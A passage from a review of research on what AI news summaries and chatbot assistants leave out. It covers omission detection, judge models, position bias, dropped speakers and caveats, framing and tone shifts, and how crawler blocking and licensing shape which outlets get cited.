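Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 matched pairs of summaries, drawn from 68 meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair had the same content, except that one left out the chosen fact. Four fairly small open models calculated the probabilities. The researchers report the results as AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary that omits its fact than to one that includes it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With several replacements per fact, the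 method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model. The best of the other methods they tried, which checked whether the summary's text implied the fact, scored 0.640.

Some of this success came from wording rather than meaning. If the source calls a design "simple" and someone changes the word to "straightforward", a summary containing "simple" may become less probable even though no fact has changed. The researchers therefore measured how much harmless rewording changed each summary's probability and subtracted that from the effect of changing the fact. Detection fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, compared with 0.713 to 0.779 for the closest unadjusted figures, which used a single replacement per fact. The adjustment removed more than half of each model's margin above chance, although the comparison is slightly uneven because only 76 of the 80 pairs had usable rewordings.

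The method responds to the chosen fact. When the researchers deleted an unrelated passage from the source instead, detection stayed near chance. But the test set is small, and 12 of the 80 pairs had construction defects, although removing those pairs changed the main scores only slightly. Detection was also better for quantities than for the reasons behind decisions, which may be a problem for news, where a missing reason can matter as much as a missing number.

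An auditor would also need the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. The user must also choose which facts to test. Someone who suspects that a summary left out the end date of the boil-water order can check for it, but the method won't help a reader who doesn't know about that date.

### Why model judges overlook missing facts

A model that reads both the source and the summary could, in principle, find omissions that nobody suspected, but an early test gave reason to doubt this. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and computer code. They gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best average score was 71%, on a measure that rewards finding the right lines and penalizes naming wrong ones. When the researchers inserted extra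 lines into poems instead, all three models they tested scored about 99%.

The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate parts of a text to each other. A gap contains no words for the model to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Still, the task was unusually easy, because the models had the original text and every missing line counted equally. Judging a news summary also requires recognizing facts in different words and deciding which ones matter.

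*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested harder cases from medicine. AI scribes are programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and a second model often checks the result. The researchers could not use doctors' notes as a standard, because all 98 they examined differed from the transcript in at least one material way. Instead, they listed facts from the transcripts and used the lists to repair the notes. They then built 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one planted error. They removed a fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

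They then compared eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices: whether the judge checked accuracy alone or completeness too, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the good one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

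In practice, a judge has only a single note, with no perfect copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the two designs that flagged the most omissions caught 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes but also flagged about 32% of the complete ones. Changing the instructions helped only a little. The researchers tested a judge they already used in their own work, whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". It caught 16% of the incomplete notes. Deleting the line lowered this to 13%, while an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 26%. All three versions wrongly flagged 12% of the complete notes.

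Breaking the task into smaller questions worked better, though it still missed most of the notes with a planted omission. A model that first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks the note for each one doesn't have to notice a gap on its own. One version checked each fact separately and flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. It caught 24.6% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another version did everything in one longer response. It caught 36.9% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

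The experiment also showed that coverage percentages change little when a fact is missing. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with a missing fact averaged 92.9%, because the missing fact was only one of about 38. On a smaller set of notes, the researchers compared two ways of using the same fact-by-fact results. Flagging notes whose average coverage fell below a cutoff caught 7.6% of the incomplete ones, while flagging notes that lacked any critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms. A news audit that reports only average coverage could likewise hide the loss of a fact readers needed.

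These numbers concern clinical notes with planted errors, and most come from judges built on one family of models. A judge from another family showed the same gap between detecting added and missing content. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also found that model judges were poor at separating complete from incomplete answers by medical chatbots, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on one set of answers and 0.50 to 0.66 on another. People may not share this weakness. The clinical-notes study cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, though they found only a quarter to a third of each.

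These results seem to conflict with model judges' better scores on other kinds of text. In the political test by Ri and colleagues, a model judge picked the summary with better coverage in 74% of pairs. Those summaries could lack many of an article's main arguments, whereas each clinical note lacked only one planted fact. A judge may recognize the more thorough summary but still overlook a single missing fact, such as a date.

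Omissions are probably harder to judge in news summaries than in clinical notes. A clinical note should record nearly everything of medical importance, so a missing fact is often a fault, but a good news summary leaves out most of its source. When the researchers flagged moderately important missing facts as well as critical ones, they caught 59% of the incomplete notes but also flagged 36% of the complete ones. A judge that treated every missing detail as a fault would flag nearly all news summaries.

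### Digests whose full input is unknown

Every method so far assumes that the evaluator has the source. For a digest, the articles that the system rejected or never found are usually unknown, so the coverage formula has no agreed denominator. Suppose a digest contains 12 important facts. If the articles it links to contain 20, its coverage is 60%. If all the articles the system retrieved contain 100, its coverage is 12%. If all the news available that day contained 600, its coverage is 2%. A company could truthfully publish the 60% figure, and a reader might think it meant coverage of all the day's news.

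Dejl and colleagues handle this by fixing a set of texts in advance and assuming it contains all the key information for a question. They argue that modern search tools make this assumption reasonable. It probably is for many factual questions, where a few good pages may contain most of the answer. It is much less safe for a request such as "the news that matters", because search failures are one reason stories go missing. If an evaluator uses the same index as the summarizer, the texts used to judge the summary will also omit any local paper the index lacks.

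Adding more sources creates a different problem, because Dejl and colleagues warn that if the set of texts contains misinformation, a model loses points for leaving it out. On the first day of a disaster, news reports may contain rumours and death tolls that are soon out of date, and a good digest should omit some of them. The evaluator therefore has to decide which reports should count, which is much the same decision that writing the digest required.

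An auditor can instead compile an independent list of the day's important stories and check the digest against it. The result depends on who compiled the list. If it comes from the front pages of five national newspapers, it will not include the boil-water notice in Ashby, Holm and Denton, and a digest that omits the notice could score 100% on both coverage and faithfulness.

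## What is lost inside a single story

Evaluators can compare summaries of single articles with the full text to see which parts of a story tend to be left out. Researchers have checked whether summaries lose later passages, speakers, qualifications, context and tone. Their texts range from broadcast interviews to parliamentary debates, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### Later passages

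Position bias is a tendency to favour material from one part of the input, usually the beginning. The common explanation is that language models make better use of the start and end of a long text than of its middle. If so, a news summary may omit a fact only because the reporter put it halfway down the story.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in summaries of 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The summaries came from GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models. The researchers split each source into three equal parts. They used another program to turn each part and the summary into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated how similar the summary was to each part. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity score was more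 than 0.05 higher for the first part than for the middle part.

By this measure, 5.94% of the summaries favoured the beginning. For the interviews alone, the share ranged from 4.0% to 6.1%, depending on the model. The average differences were tiny. GPT-3.5-turbo's interview summaries had an average similarity of 0.840 to the first third, 0.823 to the middle and 0.820 to the end. For Phi-3-mini, one of the small models, the average was 0.828 for the first third and 0.827 for the middle.

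These numbers don't measure how many facts were left out. A summary can closely match the subject matter of an interview's middle section and still omit the one sentence there that a reader needed. Drawing more on the opening isn't always a fault, because interviewers usually introduce the guest and the topic first, and reporters tend to put the most important facts at the top. A good human summary might also favor the opening, but Alessa and colleagues did not score any for comparison.

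When they tried to remove the bias by telling Llama-3-8B not to neglect any part of the Amazon reviews, the share of biased summaries rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. But the average similarity to the middle third also rose, from 0.837 to 0.881. The new summaries were closer to every part of the review, though similarity to the first part rose the most. Someone who cares about the middle of a review would probably prefer the new summaries, despite their worse bias score.

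### Speakers and viewpoints

Position bias can leave speakers out of a summary when the source is a debate. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, a period with official English translations. The debates contained 1,242 speeches. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

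Standard scores are poor at detecting when a summary leaves out a speaker. In the paper's toy example, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A summary without Ringo scored 0.71 on a common similarity measure, while a fair paraphrase of all three scored 0.62. The researchers therefore had a separate model read only the summary and reconstruct what each person had said. They compared each reconstruction with the original speech and averaged the scores. By this method, the paraphrase scored 0.56 and the summary without Ringo scored 0.51. In a check of 30 reconstructions from the real debates, human annotators judged 96% accurate.

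The two Claude models represented early speakers best. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle altogether. GPT-5 was the most even. The paper's regression shows how large the effect was. For an ordinary summary by Claude Sonnet 4, it gives

z = −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x²

predicted similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the speech's position in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The predicted similarity is 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for a speaker in the middle and 0.22 for the last. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40.

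Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly change this pattern, but dividing the work into steps did. In the most effective version, the model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then summarized all the speeches under each heading and combined the results. For Claude Sonnet 4, the predicted scores became 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28. The gap between the first speaker and the middle one fell from 0.28 to 0.12, partly because the first speaker's score dropped. A simpler version, which combined the speech summaries directly, was less dependable. According to the regression, it strengthened the preference for late speakers in Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

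This partly tests the explanation for position bias. If the middle speakers had simply said less that was important, handling their speeches separately should have changed little. The improvement suggests that their place in the input was part of the cause, although the experiment doesn't show what happened inside the models.

Once speaking order had less effect, Phi-4's summaries could be seen to include more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. The Claude models' summaries showed a similar pattern. The difference lay mainly in how much of each speech the summaries left out, and much less in false statements about it. Cunningham and colleagues link such gaps to the models' training data but did not test this. Their comparison accounts for speaking order but not for a speech's length or subject, so some of the difference may come from the speeches themselves.

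The models also represented people less faithfully if they spoke languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, which the researchers used as a rough guide to the amount of training text. This was true even when the models worked from the official English translations. The translators often went through a third language, which may have lost some of the content, and the similarity score may also be less reliable for these languages. The order of speaking had a larger effect than the language.

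When a news story presents two opposing views, a summary can leave one out. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, describes a Copilot answer about China's exports. Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two people with opposing views but mentioned only one of the views.

Summaries can also keep a viewpoint but misstate who holds it. Xia and colleagues, who audited three browser summarizers, read 880 summary sentences by hand and found 163 that the source did not fully support. In 51 of these, the problem was attribution. If one person says X and another says Y, the summary may report that both said X and Y. For example, an article credited one rights advocate with the details of planned immigration raids in Chicago, including a figure of about 200 agents, but a summary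 credited them to advocates and local officials. A reader would think that officials had backed up the number.

### Qualifications

A qualification limits a claim, as "in mice" does in a report on a memory drug. One plausible reason summaries drop qualifications is that the claim usually still makes sense without them. The studies here don't separate this from other causes, such as a tendency toward confident phrasing that a model might have learned in training.

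Peters and Chin-Yee found that AI summaries of scientific studies can leave out the limits of a finding, and they call this generalization bias. If a drug helped adults under 50 in a trial, for example, the summary might state only that it helps patients.

Summaries can also leave out the information a reader needs to interpret a number. In answer to a question from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the EBU toolkit, the cited source included the caveat that only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. The answer therefore suggests a share of 11% (25/219), when the share among events that scientists could assess was 86% (25/29). Both numbers in the answer are correct, but without the 29, a reader would probably conclude that climate change has little to do with extreme weather.

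Xia and colleagues found a smaller error in a summary of an article about Donald Trump and his Republican rival Nikki Haley. The article said Trump had made "few attempts" to reconcile with her or her supporters, but the summary said he had made none. An accuracy check can catch this error because the summary's statement is false. A summary that picks out an article's boldest claim and leaves out the discussion around it is harder to catch this way.

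In the audit, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three browsers, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were negative in all three. Most of the facts in these summaries came from the articles. The summaries were gloomier because they stated criticism and threats more directly, hedged less, and left out most of the mitigating context. One article had 20 paragraphs on a promise to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks", with quotes from both sides and detailed arithmetic. Its summaries opened with the claim that the checks would almost certainly never arrive. Another article began by reporting that firefighters had a fire under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries began with the fire breaking out, and this change of order alone made them more frightening.

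### Context

Context is the background a reader needs to understand a story. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC, provides the most extensive evidence on missing context. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, including context. To rate context, they judged whether an answer had enough information and viewpoints to be complete and not misleading for a non-expert. This is close to the test for a material omission, with a journalist judging on the reader's behalf.

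The journalists found significant problems with context in 14% of answers, with accuracy in 20%, and with sourcing in 31%. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. The figure for Gemini was 76%, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. The 14% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same journalists would find context missing from a short answer written by a colleague. The journalists also had an interest in the outcome, since their employers are pressing AI companies for more control over how assistants use their news.

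Rating a finished answer doesn't show where context was lost. The Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the *Bayesian*, a sunken yacht. The answer didn't mention that a diver had died during preparations almost a month earlier, causing a significant delay. Copilot may have found a report of the accident and left it out, or it may never have found one. Better summarizing would help only in the first case.

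In another case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and the answer quoted a Radio France segment without mentioning that it was satire. The evaluator described the answer as having "zero context, nothing". If Gemini had added "in a satirical segment", readers would have known not to treat the joke as reporting.

Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters concluded that assistants struggle with fast-moving stories and detailed information. An answer about a death toll needs to include the date of the figure and how certain it is, and a summary can easily omit both.

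The assistants did improve. In an earlier BBC round, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant problem. In the later round, the figure for the BBC's own questions was 37%. This is a better comparison than 51% with the 45% for all broadcasters, because it involves the same organization both times. It is still imperfect, because the broadcasters revised the method between rounds and switched to the free versions of the assistants. The drop also covers all kinds of problem together, so it doesn't show that missing context became less common.

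Refusals also fell, from 3% of questions in the first BBC round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113) in the international study. This is good for readers if the extra answers are complete. If they aren't, readers are missing information without knowing it, whereas a refusal would have made the gap obvious. The companies have replaced the models behind all four assistants since mid-2025, so the current rates could be considerably lower.

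### Framing

A summary can also replace information with interpretation. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The human-written summary credits a study with finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote instead that a "growing scandal" had hit the country over meat products "that contain animals". The claim of a scandal replaced both the study and the names of the animals, which were the point of the story.

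Pastorino and Moosavi estimated how often this sort of framing occurs in 15,499 summaries from 27 systems, which ranged from small early models to GPT-4. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the story through a particular interpretation, for example by selective emphasis, blame or loaded words. Three OpenAI models voted on each summary, and experts checked 320 of the verdicts. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts. They also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had labelled "not framed". The researchers used these figures to correct the totals:

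framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of summaries that the models labelled as framed. If they labelled 60% as framed, the corrected rate would be 0.467 + 0.065, or about 53%. Human-written summaries had the same rate for political news and a rate of 31% for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate in politics, and many did in health and science.

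The correction assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes with every system's summaries and with human ones, but the experts checked only model-written summaries. The study also compares each system's summary with a human summary rather than the full article, so a model that repeats the article's own angle would count as framing the story even though it added nothing.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Models with extra training on BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it. Both groups had to write very short summaries, so brevity alone can't explain the framing. The finding also suggests that a model can learn a plainer style from examples, though here it would be learning the BBC's style, including the BBC's choices about what to leave out.

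### Emotional and partisan tone

The audit by Xia and colleagues (July 2026) is the most detailed study of how summaries change the tone of news. The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, five on the left, five in the centre and five on the right. The articles dated from January 2024 to June 2025. In February and March 2026, an automated script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet and used the browser's own feature to request a summary. All three browsers produced valid summaries for 13,777 articles, a total of 41,331 summaries.

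On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. Another 2.5% contradicted the article, and the article neither confirmed nor ruled out the remaining 14.7%. Edge had the highest share of fully supported sentences at 88.3%, followed by Comet at 83.4% and Chrome at 76.6%. Most of the errors were minor. Of the 163 faulty sentences that the researchers read by hand, only nine contained a claim with no basis in the article. Each of the nine was in a different summary, however, so about one in ten of the 90 summaries in the sample included something made up.

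This score measures faithfulness, so omissions don't lower it, but useful additions can. One summary correctly described the Sensex and the Nifty as Indian stock indexes, but the sentence counted against it because the article hadn't said so. Such accurate additions made up 13% of the unverifiable sentences in the sample. The audit's title calls the browsers "broadly accurate". The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show how much of each article the summaries included.

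The researchers also used language models and other classifiers to label the tone of every article and summary. The table gives averages for the three browsers.

| Quality | Articles with it whose summaries had less | Articles without it whose summaries introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negative language | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

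Edge toned down anger most often, in 73% of angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. But the browsers often added fear. In stories about immigration, crime and the Middle East, they introduced fear into calm articles at slightly higher rates than they reduced it in fearful ones, though these differences were not statistically significant.

Labeling errors could explain some of the softening. On a test sample of 25 articles and their summaries, the automatic labels matched a human annotator's 80% of the time for anger and 74% for fear. Random errors would make some angry articles appear less angry once summarized, but they would also make some calm articles appear to turn angry. Only 2.3% did, so most of the drop in anger is probably real. It is less certain that AI caused the drop. A short text has less room for angry passages, and the audit included no summaries by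 human editors, who might also have toned the articles down.

### When a softer tone is a loss

Suppose the local paper writes that the water company's bosses should be ashamed of themselves. A summary that drops this sentence removes the reporter's opinion, and a reader who wants only the facts loses nothing. But if the paper reports that 200 residents shouted down the company's director at a public meeting, the residents' anger is itself a fact about the dispute. A summary that says they "raised concerns" is calmer, but it doesn't tell readers how serious the dispute has become.

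The figure of 56.1% combines both kinds of change. In the prompt for ideological slant, Xia and colleagues told the labelling model to ignore views that the author merely quotes or describes. In the prompt for anger, they gave no such instruction and asked only about the anger "expressed in a news report". A summary would therefore count as an improvement whether it left out the furious residents or the reporter's insult. To separate the two, researchers could restore the missing passage and see whether readers change their beliefs about the event.

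The audit's measure of "personal tone" has a similar problem. Summaries were less personal for 72.7% of the articles that had this quality, and the researchers count the change as better journalistic writing. But their definition includes both the author's opinions and individuals' stories that illustrate a wider issue. A news summary may be more objective without a columnist's opinion, but if it drops the account of a family that had to leave its home, readers may lose their best evidence of what a policy does to people. Summaries were also less engaging for 78.0% of the most vividly written articles.

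Fear can also be useful. If a report warns that contaminated water could kill a baby, a calm summary mentioning "possible health effects" might lead a parent to take less care. A good summary should be as alarming as the facts. The audit compares each summary's tone with the article's but can't show whether the article's tone was justified, so neither the softening nor the fear added in 11.7% of cases is necessarily a mistake.

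Removing partisan language can also hide a slant that remains in the choice of facts. If an article calls a senator a disgrace and lists five of her failures, readers can see its position and allow for it. A summary that drops the insult but keeps the five failures looks neutral but is still one-sided. Xia and colleagues note a similar argument, that journalists' tone and framing make their biases easier to see. The audit scored slant partly from tone and evaluative wording, so some of the reduction it found may reflect milder wording rather than a more balanced choice of facts.

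### Softening one party more than the other

The browsers softened some political positions more than others. On average, they softened 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6% of articles critical of them. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. The gap was widest in Edge, which softened 53% of pro-Republican articles and 24% of anti-Republican ones. In Comet, the figures were 31% and 20%.

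Political bias in the models could explain this, but so could differences in the articles themselves. The researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries and found that praise often depended on upbeat wording and one-sided quotation, which are easy to lose in a summary. Criticism was more often the substance of the story. For example, an article about a politician's failed policy is still about the failure after a summarizer removes the adjectives. Criticism of Democrats also tended to be a secondary theme in articles that praised Republicans, so it was easier to cut. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27% were also pro-Republican, while 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

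That explanation doesn't fully account for Edge, which summarized the same articles as the other browsers. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. In one case, Comet reported that an article argued it was misleading to blame Trump, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether he was responsible and argued that a criticism oversimplified key facts. Edge's version keeps an argument but states it more mildly. Xia and colleagues think Edge may soften pro-Republican material more strongly, though they can't see its instructions or identify the cause.

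Articles that went against their own outlet's politics also lost more of their slant. Browsers toned down 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those in centrist outlets. For left-leaning articles, the figures were 45% in right-leaning outlets and 41% in centrist ones. The outlet's name may influence the summarizer, or these articles may have been milder or more mixed to begin with. If the name does have an influence, summaries are most likely to tone down the views that the outlet's regular readers least expect to find there.

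The audit covers only English-language political news from the United States, and the companies have updated their browsers since March 2026. It measures changes in texts, not their effect on readers, so it can't show whether calmer summaries make people less hostile or less informed. The researchers had also planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, both on the right, but excluded them because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their articles, even though the articles were accessible. Comet, for example, displayed a message that it could not open Breitbart's pages because of the user's or organization's settings.

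## Which outlets and stories never reach the reader

Comet at least displayed a message when it couldn't open Breitbart's pages. A chatbot's answer to a general question about the news usually doesn't show which outlets are missing. An outlet may be missing because its owner blocked the AI company's crawler, because the search ranked it too low, or because it publishes in another language. Some stories are missing because no reporter covered them.

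### Blocking and licensing

Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers may visit which pages of their website, but compliance is voluntary. In an early test of chatbots as a source of the latest news, the Reuters Institute found ChatGPT's output depended heavily on which news sites had blocked it. The same prompt could also produce different results over time, for reasons users couldn't see.

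The BBC blocks many AI crawlers, and its journalism appears in some AI products but not others. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. An AI model wrote the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. IPPR collected the answers in October and November 2025, as Tobitt reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). The table combines Tobitt's figures with those in IPPR's *Revealed* (2026).

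| Tool | Answers that used the BBC | Most-cited news outlet | That outlet's share of news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | The Guardian | 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | 36% | BBC | 31% |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | BBC | 41% |

The BBC was absent from Gemini but was the top source in AI Overviews, although Google runs both. At the time, a publisher could opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but opting out of AI Overviews made it less visible in ordinary search results. This suggests that blocking caused the BBC's absence from Gemini. If Google's systems had rated BBC articles as irrelevant, the BBC should have done badly in both products. The 52.5% figure for AI Overviews represents only 32 answers, since Google produced an overview for 61 of the 100 queries. The difference between the products may shrink, because publishers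 have had a separate setting for Google's AI search features since July 2026.

Blocking crawlers doesn't always work. The BBC blocked Perplexity's crawlers and had threatened to sue, but Perplexity still used the BBC in more than a third of its answers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks with undeclared crawlers. According to Tobitt, Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt but also works with outside crawling companies, and that it had updated its agreements with them.

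Licences may also affect which outlets appear. OpenAI pays the Guardian to use its journalism in ChatGPT, and IPPR found the Guardian in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. But the Guardian also came first in Gemini, with 53% of answers, which a contract with OpenAI can't explain. The Guardian's website has no paywall, which may help it in both products. To isolate the effect of a licence, researchers would need to compare the same outlet before and after it signed one.

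IPPR worries that licensing will shut out small and local publishers, which are less likely to get deals. It proposes collective licensing and source labels as remedies. Its data can't show how much licensing shuts these publishers out, because the sample is small and, as IPPR warns, the sources a tool cites "can change overnight".

### When another outlet has the same facts

If ChatGPT never cites the BBC, its users may still learn most of what the BBC reported. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For 14 days in February 2026, they took articles from six BBC services in six languages and used a model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions about them. Each was about a specific detail, such as the city that would host a round of peace talks. Six chatbots with web search then answered them, usually within a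 day of the article's publication.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of its answers and got 85.0% right. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of answers and got 95.0% right. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, also never cited the BBC and got only 69.0% right, so coverage from other outlets wasn't enough for every model to do well. Still, the results for Claude and GPT-5 show that a model can get most of the facts right while rarely or never citing a particular outlet.

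The scores probably overstate how much a reader would learn. A model can guess from the five options, and it may already know the background to a story. When the researchers switched off web search, the models still answered 51% to 61% of the questions from the US and Canada service correctly. In a one-day test in April, average accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% without them. Every question also pointed the chatbot toward a detail that a reader of a general digest might not know to ask about.

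Paywalls seem to keep fewer facts from readers than one might expect, for the same reason. Bridgman and Owen (2026), at McGill University in Canada, tested four chatbots for *AI News Audit*. They selected 140 articles published in February 2026 by seven Canadian outlets, three free and four with paywalls. They asked the chatbots a general question about each article's subject, such as what was happening with suburban malls and condo development around Toronto. The chatbots could search the web but were not told to cite sources. Another AI model compared each answer with the article and judged whether the answer contained any of the article's distinctive reporting, such as its main findings or the people it named.

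The answers reproduced at least part of the reporting for 64% of the paywalled articles and 70% of the free ones. Across both groups, 56.8% of answers contained only part of the reporting, 7.9% closely paraphrased it and 1.6% copied it word for word. An answer with only part of the reporting may still lack the fact a reader needed, so these percentages don't measure how fully the answers covered the articles.

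Often the chatbot had found a free version of the story. In a small check of the consumer apps, Claude gave facts the Toronto Star had reported about a cancelled condo project at Cloverdale Mall but credited them to Toronto Life, a free site. The logs also contained direct citations of paywalled pages and long passages copied from them. Bridgman and Owen couldn't tell whether the models had got past the paywall or found a stored copy elsewhere.

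An assistant can still warn readers about a boil-water notice if the local paper has blocked its crawler, as long as it finds the notice on another site. The water company will probably post the notice on its own website, and the council may repeat it. In IPPR's test, government websites were the second most common kind of source, at 23%, after news outlets at 40%.

But suppose the paper's reporter has also discovered that the company postponed repairs to the failed pump. The company has little reason to publish that, and a national outlet may not pick it up for days. If the assistant can't use the paper, its user gets the warning without learning who was responsible. Readers therefore lose the most from blocking and paywalls when an outlet has found something that nobody else has. Publishers also have the best reason to charge for this kind of reporting.

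### How narrow the range of outlets is

One missing outlet may not matter much, but a reader who sees only a few outlets depends more on what those few chose to report. In May 2025, Minici and colleagues measured the range of outlets that three models drew on. Every evening for a week, they asked each model for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war, US tariffs and Poland's presidential election. They also searched Google News for the same topics, with the location set to the United States.

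| System | Links returned | Distinct websites | Average outlets per topic | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 | 0.61 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 | 0.78 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o-Mini is the easiest to compare with Google News because it returned almost as many links. Those links came from fewer than half as many websites, so each site received 13 on average, compared with about six in Google News. Gemini's low total is harder to interpret because it returned only about half of the 1,680 articles the researchers requested. Its average per topic was below Google's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The differences for Claude and GPT-4o-Mini were significant, even after the researchers accounted for the number of links.

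The last column shows how evenly a system spreads its links among the outlets it uses. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is 0 when every outlet appears equally often and approaches 1 when a single outlet gets nearly everything. The formula compares every outlet with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of times outlet i appears, and x̄ is the average number of appearances. Suppose a chatbot returns ten links to four outlets, which appear 1, 1, 2 and 6 times. The average is 2.5. The differences between the six possible pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the top line is 32, and

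G = 32 / (2 × 4² × 2.5) = 0.40.

Claude matched Google News on this index, at 0.61 each. A reader might conclude that the two offer an equally broad view of the news, but the index counts only outlets that appear at least once. A system that used five outlets equally would score a perfect 0 while leaving out every other outlet on the web. Claude's list has 134 fewer websites than Google's. Adding 134 outlets with no appearances, to make the lists equally long, would change Claude's index to

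1 − (157/291) × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.79.

This adjustment is only an illustration, because some of the sites Claude used were not in Google's list, but it shows why an auditor needs the number of outlets as well as the index. The paper's abstract also slightly overstates its results. It describes the attention of language models in general as more uneven, but in the comparison by topic, only GPT-4o-Mini was significantly more unequal than Google News.

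A shorter list of outlets can be more reliable. The outlets GPT-4o-Mini chose had a higher average rating for factual reliability than Google's, according to the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check, while the average for Claude's was slightly lower. Claude also linked more often to official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch. A reader who gets a government's statement instead of a reporter's article may learn exactly what the government announced but miss criticism of it.

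Minici and colleagues repeated the test with descriptions of the reader's age, sex, wealth and politics, and the patterns did not change significantly. However, they tested only national and international topics, not local or regional news, and the companies that made the three models have since replaced them.

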